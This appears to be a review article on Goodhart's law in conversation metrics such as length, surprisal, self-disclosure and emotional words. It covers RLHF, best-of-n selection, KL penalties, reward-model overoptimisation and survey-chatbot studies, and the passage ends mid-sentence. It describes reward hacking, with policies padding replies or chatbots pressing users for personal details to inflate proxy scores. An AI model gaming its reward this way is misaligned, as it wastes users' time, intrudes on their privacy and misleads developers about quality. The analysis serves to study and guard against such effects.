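# Goodhart's law in conversation metrics: optimising for response length, self-disclosure and emotional words

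## Conversation metrics, informativeness and Goodhart's law

Conversation metrics measure the text that passes between a person and a conversational system, such as an assistant or a survey chatbot. Developers use them to compare systems, choose between candidate replies and train the models that write those replies. The easiest metrics to compute are counts of the words, first-person pronouns or emotional words in a reply. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. For example, a developer who trains a system to raise one of these counts will probably succeed, but the conversation may not improve.

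Suppose a traveller tells a railway's assistant that she has missed her train to Leeds and asks when the next one leaves. One possible reply is "22:47 from platform 3, and your ticket is still valid." Another is "Oh no, I am so sorry, missing a train is horrible and I can feel how upset and worried you must be. I really hope you are happy and safe at home soon, and I would love to help with anything else you need." Only the short reply gives her the departure time, but the long one scores higher on word count (44 to 10) and on emotional words (7 to 0, counting sorry, horrible, upset, worried, hope, happy and love).

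The two counts are proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. Here that thing is informativeness, or how much relevant, specific and non-redundant content a reply gives for the purpose of the conversation. Informativeness depends on that purpose, so if the traveller had written that she was stranded and frightened, some of the sympathy would have belonged in a good answer. Decoupling happens when optimising a proxy metric weakens or reverses the link between the metric and its target.

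### Measuring informativeness

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) treated talk as a cooperative effort with a more or less shared purpose, and listed maxims that speakers expect one another to follow. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. Grice compared this to repairing a car, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant".

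Grice had doubts about the second half of the quantity maxim, which is not to give more information than required. He thought that excess information might only waste time, and that the maxim of relation might already rule it out. But he also saw that it could do harm by raising side issues and can send hearers looking for a point that is not there. He also conceded that he had written the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, which is too narrow because they also talk to influence one another.

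The maxims come without units. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, supplied some for a field study in which about 600 video-game players gave their opinions of two game trailers, half of them to a chatbot and half on an ordinary web survey. For quantity they used surprisal, a measure from information theory of how unexpected a word is. A word's surprisal is the base-2 logarithm of one over its frequency in the language, and its unit is the bit. A word that makes up one in every 16 words of English has a surprisal of 4 bits, and a one-in-a-million word has about 20. Xiao and colleagues averaged each word's frequency F over four collections of English text, then added up the surprisal of every word in a response:

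Informativeness = Σ log₂ (1 / F(word))

A word's relative frequency can't exceed one, so its surprisal can't be negative, and adding a word never lowers the total. If the 44 words of the sympathetic railway reply average 8 bits each, the total is 352. The ten words of the useful reply would have to average more than 35 bits to score higher, and a word with that surprisal occurs less than once in 30 billion words. The formula also has no term for context, so "platform" gets the same score in an answer about trains as in one about shoes, and gets it again each time it recurs. Among the 582 people who completed the survey, this score correlated with word count at 0.84, and the arithmetic alone would produce much of that correlation.

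Grice asked for as much information as the exchange requires, but Xiao and colleagues restate his maxim as being "as informative as possible", and their sum of word surprisals has no upper limit. *Designing Effective Interview Chatbots* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) rescales each word's surprisal to between 0 and 1 before adding. The most common word in the vocabulary then adds nothing to the total, but every other word still increases it.

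Human readers can judge qualities that the sum doesn't measure, such as specificity and relevance. In the game-trailer study, two researchers coded 5,238 responses for specificity on a scale from 0 to 2, without knowing whether a response came from the chatbot or the web survey. "I love it, it looks interesting" scored 0. "I am interested in the game and I really like the graphic" scored 1 because it named something in particular. A response that described the trailer's range of scenes, characters, weapons and ways of fighting scored 2. The coders also rated relevance, from 0 for an answer unrelated to the question, such as a string of random letters, to 2 for one that answered it directly. A response that missed the question but offered something useful could score 1. The coders agreed closely, with values of Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, ranging from 0.80 to 0.99.

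The drawback is that coding responses takes a lot of work. The survey collected more than 11,000 free-text responses, and the team coded fewer than half of them because coding them all would have taken too much effort. A word count takes almost no work and is available as soon as the reply arrives.

Length is also a sensible proxy for informativeness as long as it isn't rewarded. A player with more to report needs more words, so a long answer is some evidence of a full one. For example, the three sample responses for specificity 0, 1 and 2 are 6, 12 and 53 words long. In real conversations, the strength of this evidence differs between metrics.

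### Whose words the metric scores

Some metrics score the assistant's own words, as in the railway example. Han and colleagues compute a chatbot's "level of empathy" as the number of empathetic words in its messages divided by the total number of words. Their word list contains the top 15 content words from each of 32 emotion categories in a collection of empathetic dialogues. They chose this method over more sophisticated ones so that designers without training data or expertise in language processing could use it. Dividing by the total removes the advantage of length, but an empty reply can still score well. If the list held the seven emotional words above, the sympathetic reply would score 7/44, or 0.16, and the useful reply would score 0.

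Other metrics score the human's reply as a sign of how well the assistant asked. Developers of survey and interview chatbots use these metrics because the chatbots exist to get good answers from people. Xiao and colleagues used the word count of a person's responses as a sign of engagement. They also measured self-disclosure, meaning how much a speaker reveals about themselves, by counting the attributes people mentioned when introducing themselves, such as age, gender and hobbies. Counting first-person pronouns is a common substitute because software can do it without understanding the text.

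When the score depends on the human's reply, the chatbot can raise it only by influencing what the person writes. Better questions can do this, but so can asking for more than the survey needs, pressing for personal details, or taking an emotional tone that the person then matches. Padded answers also take up the person's time and sometimes compromise their privacy. To discourage chatbots from pressing for personal details, Han and colleagues penalise them according to a "privacy intrusion rate", the share of sensitive words in users' replies.

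### Feedback loops

A metric decouples from what it is meant to measure only if there is a feedback loop, a process in which scores of past text change later text. The four loops that matter for conversation metrics are training on human preferences, selection among candidate replies, learning within a session, and revision by hand or by prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between replies and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the language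 model being trained the policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability that it gives reply y to prompt x.

Even if nobody counts words, a reward model can learn to favour longer or warmer replies if the people who supplied the preferences leaned towards them. The policy can then learn the same preference from the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages of model training, and Lambert describes the stage it dominates as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, a description that covers both length and warmth.

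Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model. The system draws n candidate replies, scores them and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Imagine that the railway's assistant produces the useful reply nine times in ten and the longer, sympathetic one the tenth time, and that the score is a word count. A traveller sees the sympathetic reply 10% of the time with a single draw, 34% with n = 4 and 81% with n = 16.

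To say how far a policy π has moved from the policy π₀ it started as, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log₂ [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The sum runs over every possible reply. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new one favours replies that the old one seldom gave. In the railway example, best-of-4 is 0.3 bits from the starting point and best-of-16 is 2.0 bits from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) plots the effects of reinforcement learning and best-of-n against this KL distance, and reports that reinforcement learning achieves less optimisation than best-of-n at the same distance.

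KL divergence also serves as a brake during training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the quantity that training maximises as

J = E[(1 − β) r(y|x) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)]

where E is the average over the policy's replies, r is the reward model's score and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how hard the brake bites. With β at 0 only the score counts. The penalty is there because a policy that is free to drift may end up with text that the reward model scores highly and that is nonetheless poor or unnatural, which researchers call reward hacking.

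A chatbot can also learn within one session. It must choose its next question immediately, so it needs a score that software can compute without human coders. *AURA* (2025) presents a survey chatbot that combines the length, self-disclosure, emotional intensity and specificity of each reply into such a score, and treats a rise in the score as a reward. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026), which sets out the same framework for university campus surveys, explains that the system estimates the expected value of its questioning strategies and revises those estimates during the conversation as the quality of replies changes. If someone has given long answers to sympathy and short ones to requests for examples, such a system will tend to offer that person more sympathy. It has only a handful of replies to learn from, so one rambling answer can change its estimates considerably.

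In the remaining loop, a person or program revises a prompt, script or draft in the light of its scores, without a learning algorithm. Han and colleagues built iChatProfile for this purpose. It computes their metrics from transcripts of pilot interviews and compares each question's scores with a threshold, by default the scores of the opening question. Where informativeness is too low, the tool suggests that the designer explain the question better or give the chatbot active-listening skills, and the designer then edits the chatbot. In a comparison of ten chatbots with 1,349 users, those whose designers had the tool did better on interview quality and user experience. Revising a chatbot to improve proxy scores can evidently do some good, but the framework's only measure of response quality is the surprisal sum, so part of the gain is in the proxy itself. A language model that redrafts its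 own reply after receiving a score is in the same position as the designer, except that it isn't free to ignore a bad suggestion.

### The origin of Goodhart's law

The law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable statistical relation between the amount of money in Britain, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for giving up direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred indicator, though it held for narrow money. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributed much of this to the new regime, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed, which raised the money figures without any matching purchase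 of goods. He noticed that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator. In a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he said that when a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity collapses. Reference works, including the glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, now quote the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). Her version doesn't mention governments or statistics, so it applies to a word count as well as to a money supply. It doesn't explain why the link breaks, and theorists have since distinguished four variants of the law by their mechanism.

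## What theory predicts when a correlated proxy is optimised

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants of the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, and all four can affect a word count.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose a survey company keeps the longest 1% of answers because long answers tend to be informative. Some of these answers are long because the writer had a lot to report, and others because the writer is wordy. On average, they will be less informative than their length suggests, though still more informative than a random sample. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless describes it as the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a metric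 is can use Bayes' rule to correct for the noise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a metric outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. If survey answers run from 5 to 60 words, each extra word may well add some detail, but that is not evidence about a 600-word answer. The benefit of length may level off somewhere above 60 words. Very long answers may also come from a different process, such as a model stuck repeating a paragraph. This variant is harder to anticipate because it does not show up in typical replies.

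In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the metric without changing what made it informative. A counsellor who notices that a client is frightened will probably use more emotional words and also give better support. Instructing a chatbot to use more emotional words raises the count, but it doesn't make the chatbot better at noticing fear. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI describe the equivalent problem for length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If informativeness makes answers both longer and better, a reward model may learn to score length, and optimising that score produces longer answers of the same quality.

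Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. Survey respondents who are paid by the word, for example, can pad their answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this response to an incentive a "cobra effect", after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A vendor that knows a buyer ranks chatbots by self-disclosure could tune its product to ask about users' health and families.

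### A numerical model of padding

A small model shows how a useful length metric can become harmful. Let X be the content of a reply and P its padding, both normally distributed, independent and measured from their averages. Content has variance 1 and padding has variance s. The length of the reply is L = X + P, and its value to the reader is V = X − cP, where c is the cost of reading one unit of padding. The slope of value on length is then

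Cov(V, L) / Var(L) = (1 − cs) / (1 + s)

Content raises both length and value, which contributes the 1 in the numerator. Padding raises length but lowers value, which contributes the −cs. If c = 0.5 and padding varies little between replies, with s = 0.5, the slope is 0.5, so each extra unit of length goes with half a unit of extra value. If the policy learns to vary its padding much more, with s = 4 and the same c, the slope is −0.2. The slope changes sign at s = 1/c, which is 2 here.

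Now suppose that a developer draws 16 replies and keeps the longest. The expected maximum of 16 normal draws is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these average changes:

| Best-of-16 selection on length | s = 0.5 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of length | 1.22 | 2.24 |
| Change in length | +2.16 | +3.95 |
| Change in content | +1.44 | +0.79 |
| Change in padding | +0.72 | +3.16 |
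| Change in value | +1.08 | −0.79 |

A developer who tracked only length would think selection worked better in the second case. The chosen replies contain more content than average, but the reader has to get through so much padding that the replies are worth less overall.

Selecting harder from the s = 0.5 policy would never reverse the slope. Even best-of-1,000 would keep raising value, to about 1.98. Reversing the slope requires changing the policy itself, which training can do but best-of-n can't. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests why training might increase padding. Its "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" says that a reward model compresses many human criteria into one number, which retains surface features such as verbosity and politeness. Optimisation favours these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. The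 hypothesis organises known cases but doesn't supply a value for s.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives a general slope formula for a goal and an error that are normally distributed and may be correlated. The padding slope is a special case. The paper assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. Under that assumption, raising the cut-off on the metric raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between the two shrinks towards zero among the replies above the cut-off. The paper calls this outcome "benign". A weak correlation among top-scoring replies therefore does not by itself show harm. The s = 4 policy breaks the assumption, because its value has a variance of 2 and its error, L − V, has a variance of 9.

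### Overoptimisation curves

In the padding model, selection on length either helps or harms throughout, but in many experiments true reward first rises and then falls. A three-reply example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can produce this pattern. A policy gives replies A and B 49% of the time each and reply C 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, which could be a count of emotional words. C has by far the highest spurious score. The proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

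Over the policy's ordinary replies, the correlation between this proxy and true quality is 0.88. At small n, best-of-n selection mostly replaces B with A, and average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four. Larger samples are more likely to include a C, which is always selected when present, so average quality drops to 0.76 at n = 16 and 0.47 at n = 100.

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They scored 100,000 pairs of replies with this model and labelled the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

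They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two formulas fitted well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The logarithms are natural, so KL divergence is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If no two replies tie, the divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

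Close to the starting point, the α term dominates and the gold reward rises. The β term grows faster and eventually cancels the gain. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, it would peak at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidate replies) and return to its starting level at d = 5 (25 nats). With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

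Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the policy away from the kinds of reply the reward model was trained on. Regressional Goodhart appears earlier, when the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score. Larger proxy models had smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, because the policy followed the same curve but stopped sooner. They warned that this might depend on their training settings.

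Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. A weakness of the set-up is that the gold reward comes from another model. If the gold model and its proxies all score long replies higher, padding will raise the gold reward, and the curve will understate the harm to readers. Gao and colleagues describe the gap between labels and what people actually want as their main limitation. They also report that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

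Later research supports the general pattern more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits their results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula's error is half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fits about as well as the formula. In the same experiments, small models and models kept close to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length.

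*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and an immediate fall. The padding model gives a steady rise at s = 0.5 and an immediate fall at s = 4.

### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy would be safe however hard a developer optimised it. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward, and unhackable if no switch would do this.

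In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Rewarding the attic and bedroom equally is safe. The robot might ignore the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worse for the owner.

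The robot in this example follows fixed plans, whereas language models sample their replies from a distribution. This randomness makes the definition much harder to satisfy. Suppose there are three possible replies of 10, 20 and 40 words, worth 0, 8 and 10 to the reader. Ranking them by word count or by value gives the same order. A policy that always gives the 20-word reply has an average value of 8. Switching to a policy that picks the shortest or longest reply with equal probability raises the average length to 25 words but lowers the average value to 5.

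Every such mixture is ruled out only if value rises linearly with word count, in which case the count ranks all policies exactly as value does. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same holds when the set is limited to policies that are close to optimal, or to those that are almost deterministic. But for any finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

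Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would be very unlikely to find. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. The theorem still matters when a word count is corrected by subtracting a penalty for length. Unless the corrected score ranks policies exactly as value does, it remains hackable, and optimisation pressure can shift from the corrected bias to one correlated with it, which is known as reward bias substitution.

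### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal in ordinary behaviour, so they call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the behaviour of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

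One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. When the team optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps hardly moved.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward, provided that the new policy never does anything the base policy never did:

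Gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far a policy has moved. It is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the new policy's replies.

The bound is cautious in the padding model. With s = 0.5, the correlation between length and value is 0.58. Best-of-4 selection has a χ² of 1.29, so the bound guarantees that value will rise by at least 0.18 standard deviations, but the actual rise is 0.59. At best-of-16 the bound is negative and no longer guarantees a rise, although value rises by 1.02.

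Chi-squared divergence penalises making rare replies more common far more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose training raises the probability of a reply from one in a million under the base policy to one in a hundred. This adds about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence and about 100 to χ². Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a chi-squared penalty for RLHF. In their RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, training without a penalty cut the median true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. This difference is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between repeated KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better. The team did not train directly on the larger reward model because they found that strong optimisation could hack it too.

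*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that the correlation places no constraint on rewards for behaviour that the base policy never shows. For example, if a base policy never writes 5,000-word replies, its correlation between length and value gives no information about how valuable such replies would be.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well a KL penalty protects depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. It models proxy reward as true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

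Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur in one reply in 100 million. If the policy changes so that they occur in one reply in 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. A policy can achieve the same rise by producing errors above a million once in 100,000 replies, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. Almost all of its replies are the same as before, so their true value has barely changed.

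If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any proxy reward within any KL limit while being no more useful than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is light-tailed, a KL limit restricts it much more. For example, if the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the starting policy could raise its average error by at most 0.14.

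Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and the error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Without independence, the result can fail. In the padding model, everything is normally distributed, and so light-tailed, but selecting for length is still harmful when s = 4 because the error consists of padding, which reduces value. Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate independence.

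When the error has a heavy tail, how it relates to the goal affects how bad the result is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that a power-law error that is independent of the goal and has a thicker tail makes the metric and the goal negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Optimising the metric then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

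Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether heavy tails are a practical concern. They used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't an immediate danger for these models. However, they tested only two small models, and light-tailed rewards don't strictly imply light-tailed errors.

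A bounded reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The share of emotional words in a reply can't exceed 1, whereas a raw word count is limited only by the longest reply the system allows. A bounded metric can still diverge from what it is meant to measure, though less severely, as when an empty reply gets a high empathy score.

### How soon decoupling comes

A developer would like to know how much optimisation a given metric can take. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer part of this question by relating it to the amount of preference data. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

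√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of N normal draws is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. They recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), where p is the fraction of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If p were 1%, then 300,000 comparisons would give a log(pM) of about 8 nats.

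They tested the relation using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, far more than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. With either fit, more data brings diminishing returns, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40%. The relation describes how a safe budget grows with data, but a developer would still have to find the budget's scale by experiment.

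*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". However little information a proxy carries about the true goal, a suitable proxy can improve on the status quo if it is optimised weakly enough. Optimising a proxy strongly enough ends in catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. The theorem is similarly incomplete because it proves that a useful level of optimisation exists but doesn't give that level for word count or any other particular metric.

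The other theories also depend on quantities that are hard to know in advance. In the padding model, the slope changes sign at s = 2 if c is 0.5, but at s = 10 if readers skim padding more easily and c is 0.1. Developers would have to study readers to find c and train the policy to find s. To estimate α and β, they would have to optimise against the proxy and measure the true reward along the way. They can estimate r before any optimisation by asking people to rate a sample of ordinary replies, but a high r doesn't guarantee that optimising the proxy will improve the replies. In the three-reply example r was 0.88, and keeping the highest-scoring of 19 replies was already worse than not selecting.

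## Measurement studies: do length, self-disclosure and emotional words track informativeness?

To measure how well a metric tracks informativeness before anyone optimises it, researchers need ordinary replies and a separate judgement of each reply's quality. Survey and interview studies supply both, because the people who run them have to judge the answers anyway. Most of the evidence is therefore about what people write to an interviewer, and much less is about what an assistant writes.

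### Length and quality in ordinary answers

In the game-trailer study by Xiao and colleagues, a panel company split its pool of players at random between a chatbot and a web form. Both used the same questions, wording and order. The chatbot also acknowledged answers, asked for more detail and encouraged people who tried to dodge a question. The study tested all these features together, so the results can't show which mattered. Participants earned the same reward for finishing, however long they took.

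The team combined its human ratings into a response quality index:

Response quality index = Σ relevance × clarity × specificity

The sum covers the nine questions that mattered most to the market research firm behind the survey. Each rating ranges from 0 to 2, so an answer can add at most 8, and an irrelevant or entirely generic answer adds nothing.

| Average per completed survey | Chatbot | Web form | Difference |
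|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 90.1 | 64.0 | +41% |
| Informativeness (summed surprisal, bits) | 283.3 | 203.5 | +39% |
| Relevance | 15.7 | 14.1 | +12% |
| Response quality index | 27.3 | 21.7 | +26% |
| Personal attributes in self-introduction | 5.2 | 3.6 | +45% |

The chatbot drew answers that were both longer and better, though quality rose by less than length did. The rise in informativeness tells us almost nothing beyond the word count. Dividing the averages gives 3.14 bits per word for the chatbot and 3.18 for the web form, so the chatbot's respondents did not use rarer words. They just used more of them. (Both figures are below the 4 bits or so that even "the" should score, so the published totals probably use a different unit or leave some words out.)

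Across participants, word count correlated at 0.55 with specificity, 0.41 with clarity and 0.31 with relevance. Length therefore accounted for about 30% of the variation in specificity. Time spent on the survey, another easy measure of engagement, barely correlated with any of the three ratings.

Part of the link between length and quality may come from people who made no effort. Of the 300 people who completed the web form, 27 gave only gibberish or bogus answers, compared with 7 of the 282 who completed the chatbot survey. If such answers are mostly short, they would strengthen the correlation even if a sincere 30-word answer were no better than a sincere 20-word one.

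Researchers interview people to get material for their findings, and specificity and relevance are only signs that a response provides it. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) tested how well ten measures tracked a response's contribution to the findings. They collected 343 interview transcripts from 14 completed research projects, on subjects ranging from drug shortages to school-age athletes, and divided them into 16,940 exchanges. A language model, GPT-5.4, compared each response with the results section of the project's paper and scored from 1 to 5 how likely the response was to have contributed to it. On a sample of 100 exchanges, the model's scores agreed with the median human rating about as well as the three human annotators' ratings agreed with one another.

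Ivey and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how much quality changes with each measure when the others stay fixed. A one-standard-deviation rise in relevance to the study's research questions was associated with a rise of 0.536 standard deviations in quality. The figure was 0.137 for how well a response showed the personal significance of a belief or experience, 0.056 for specificity and 0.048 for length. Average surprisal per word had a coefficient of 0.009, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they replaced average surprisal and length with total surprisal, the measure used in the game-trailer study, total surprisal had a coefficient of 0.041 and the regression explained no more of the variation in quality than before. They conclude that surprisal predicts quality only as a proxy for length.

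The coefficient of 0.048 means that length adds little once someone has judged the content. Word count could still be useful on its own, since long answers may contribute more by containing more relevant detail, a benefit that the regression includes under relevance and specificity. Even the small contribution from length could be inflated if the model that scored quality has a length bias, meaning a tendency to score longer replies higher at equal quality.

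### Interviewers that draw longer answers

People who write long answers may differ from people who write short ones, so a correlation across people doesn't show what happens when an interviewer gets someone to write more. Experiments that randomly assign the interviewer come closer to measuring that effect.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a person or an AI system about times when the students had needed academic help. The AI-led interviews produced 65% more text in about the same time, averaging 3,244 characters against 1,968. The extra text came from extra questions, with students answering an average of 31 from the AI and 14 from the human interviewers. The human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read an answer and write a follow-up, compared with 3 seconds for the AI.

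AI-led interviews produced more text in total, but individual answers were shorter, averaging 112 characters against 150 with human interviewers, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The total also depended on the study's limit of 44 questions, which seven of the 20 AI-led interviews reached. A higher limit would probably have produced still more text.

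Two coders rated specificity from 1 to 5. The AI-led interviews averaged 3.6 and the human-led ones 3.8, a difference that was not significant. But with so few students, the interval around the estimated difference ran from 0.71 points in favour of the human interviewers to 0.36 in favour of the AI. The humans may still have drawn noticeably more specific answers.

These ratings describe the typical answer, so an AI-led interview could still contain more detail in total, and more repetition, because it has twice as many answers. Five students, all in AI-led interviews, used a button to skip questions a total of 22 times. Guven and colleagues suggest that the later follow-ups may have felt repetitive, and warn that length can reflect verbosity as much as depth.

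An earlier and much smaller experiment had the opposite result for the length of individual answers. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) compared five AI-led interviews about politics with six that students conducted. Answers to the AI averaged 52 words, compared with 33 for answers to the students, but coders rated them less specific (3.1 compared with 3.6). People spoke their answers to the students and mostly typed them to the AI, which could have affected both measures. Eleven interviews are too few to establish a difference, but they show that longer answers need not be more specific.

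The best evidence that prompting people for longer answers can improve those answers comes from a web survey of 1,800 people. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly divided respondents into three groups. In one group, a chatbot could ask a single follow-up after each open question, usually a request to elaborate. Coders who didn't know which group an answer came from judged the original answer together with the reply to the follow-up. On the two opinion questions, the chatbot group's answers were substantially more likely than the control group's to contain specific details and reasons, and no more likely to contain redundant material.

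However, the interviews that produced this improvement took six minutes on average instead of three, and respondents were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to drop out at the first question. Those who stayed rated the survey slightly worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction.

Barari and colleagues also measured information with formulas. One was Shannon entropy, which is high when a response spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary:

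H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each distinct word's share of the response. If a response uses n different words once each, its entropy is log₂ n, which is 3 bits for eight words and 4 bits for 16. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher entropy, and the follow-up answers were longer and higher in entropy than the originals.

Another formula was the KL divergence between the words in one response and the words in everyone's responses to the same question. It did not rise, which the team took as a sign that the follow-up answers added little new information to the sample. But KL divergence, as normally defined, includes a penalty for length. For a response of n words with no repeats, it equals the words' average surprisal, measured against the pooled responses, minus log₂ n, so doubling the response with new, equally unusual words lowers it by one bit. The human ratings are better evidence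 than either formula, because neither formula can separate new information from a change in length.

Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, tried to repair the length metric by weighting it. They scored each response's relevance to the research questions from 0 to 2, multiplied the score by the response's length and added up the results:

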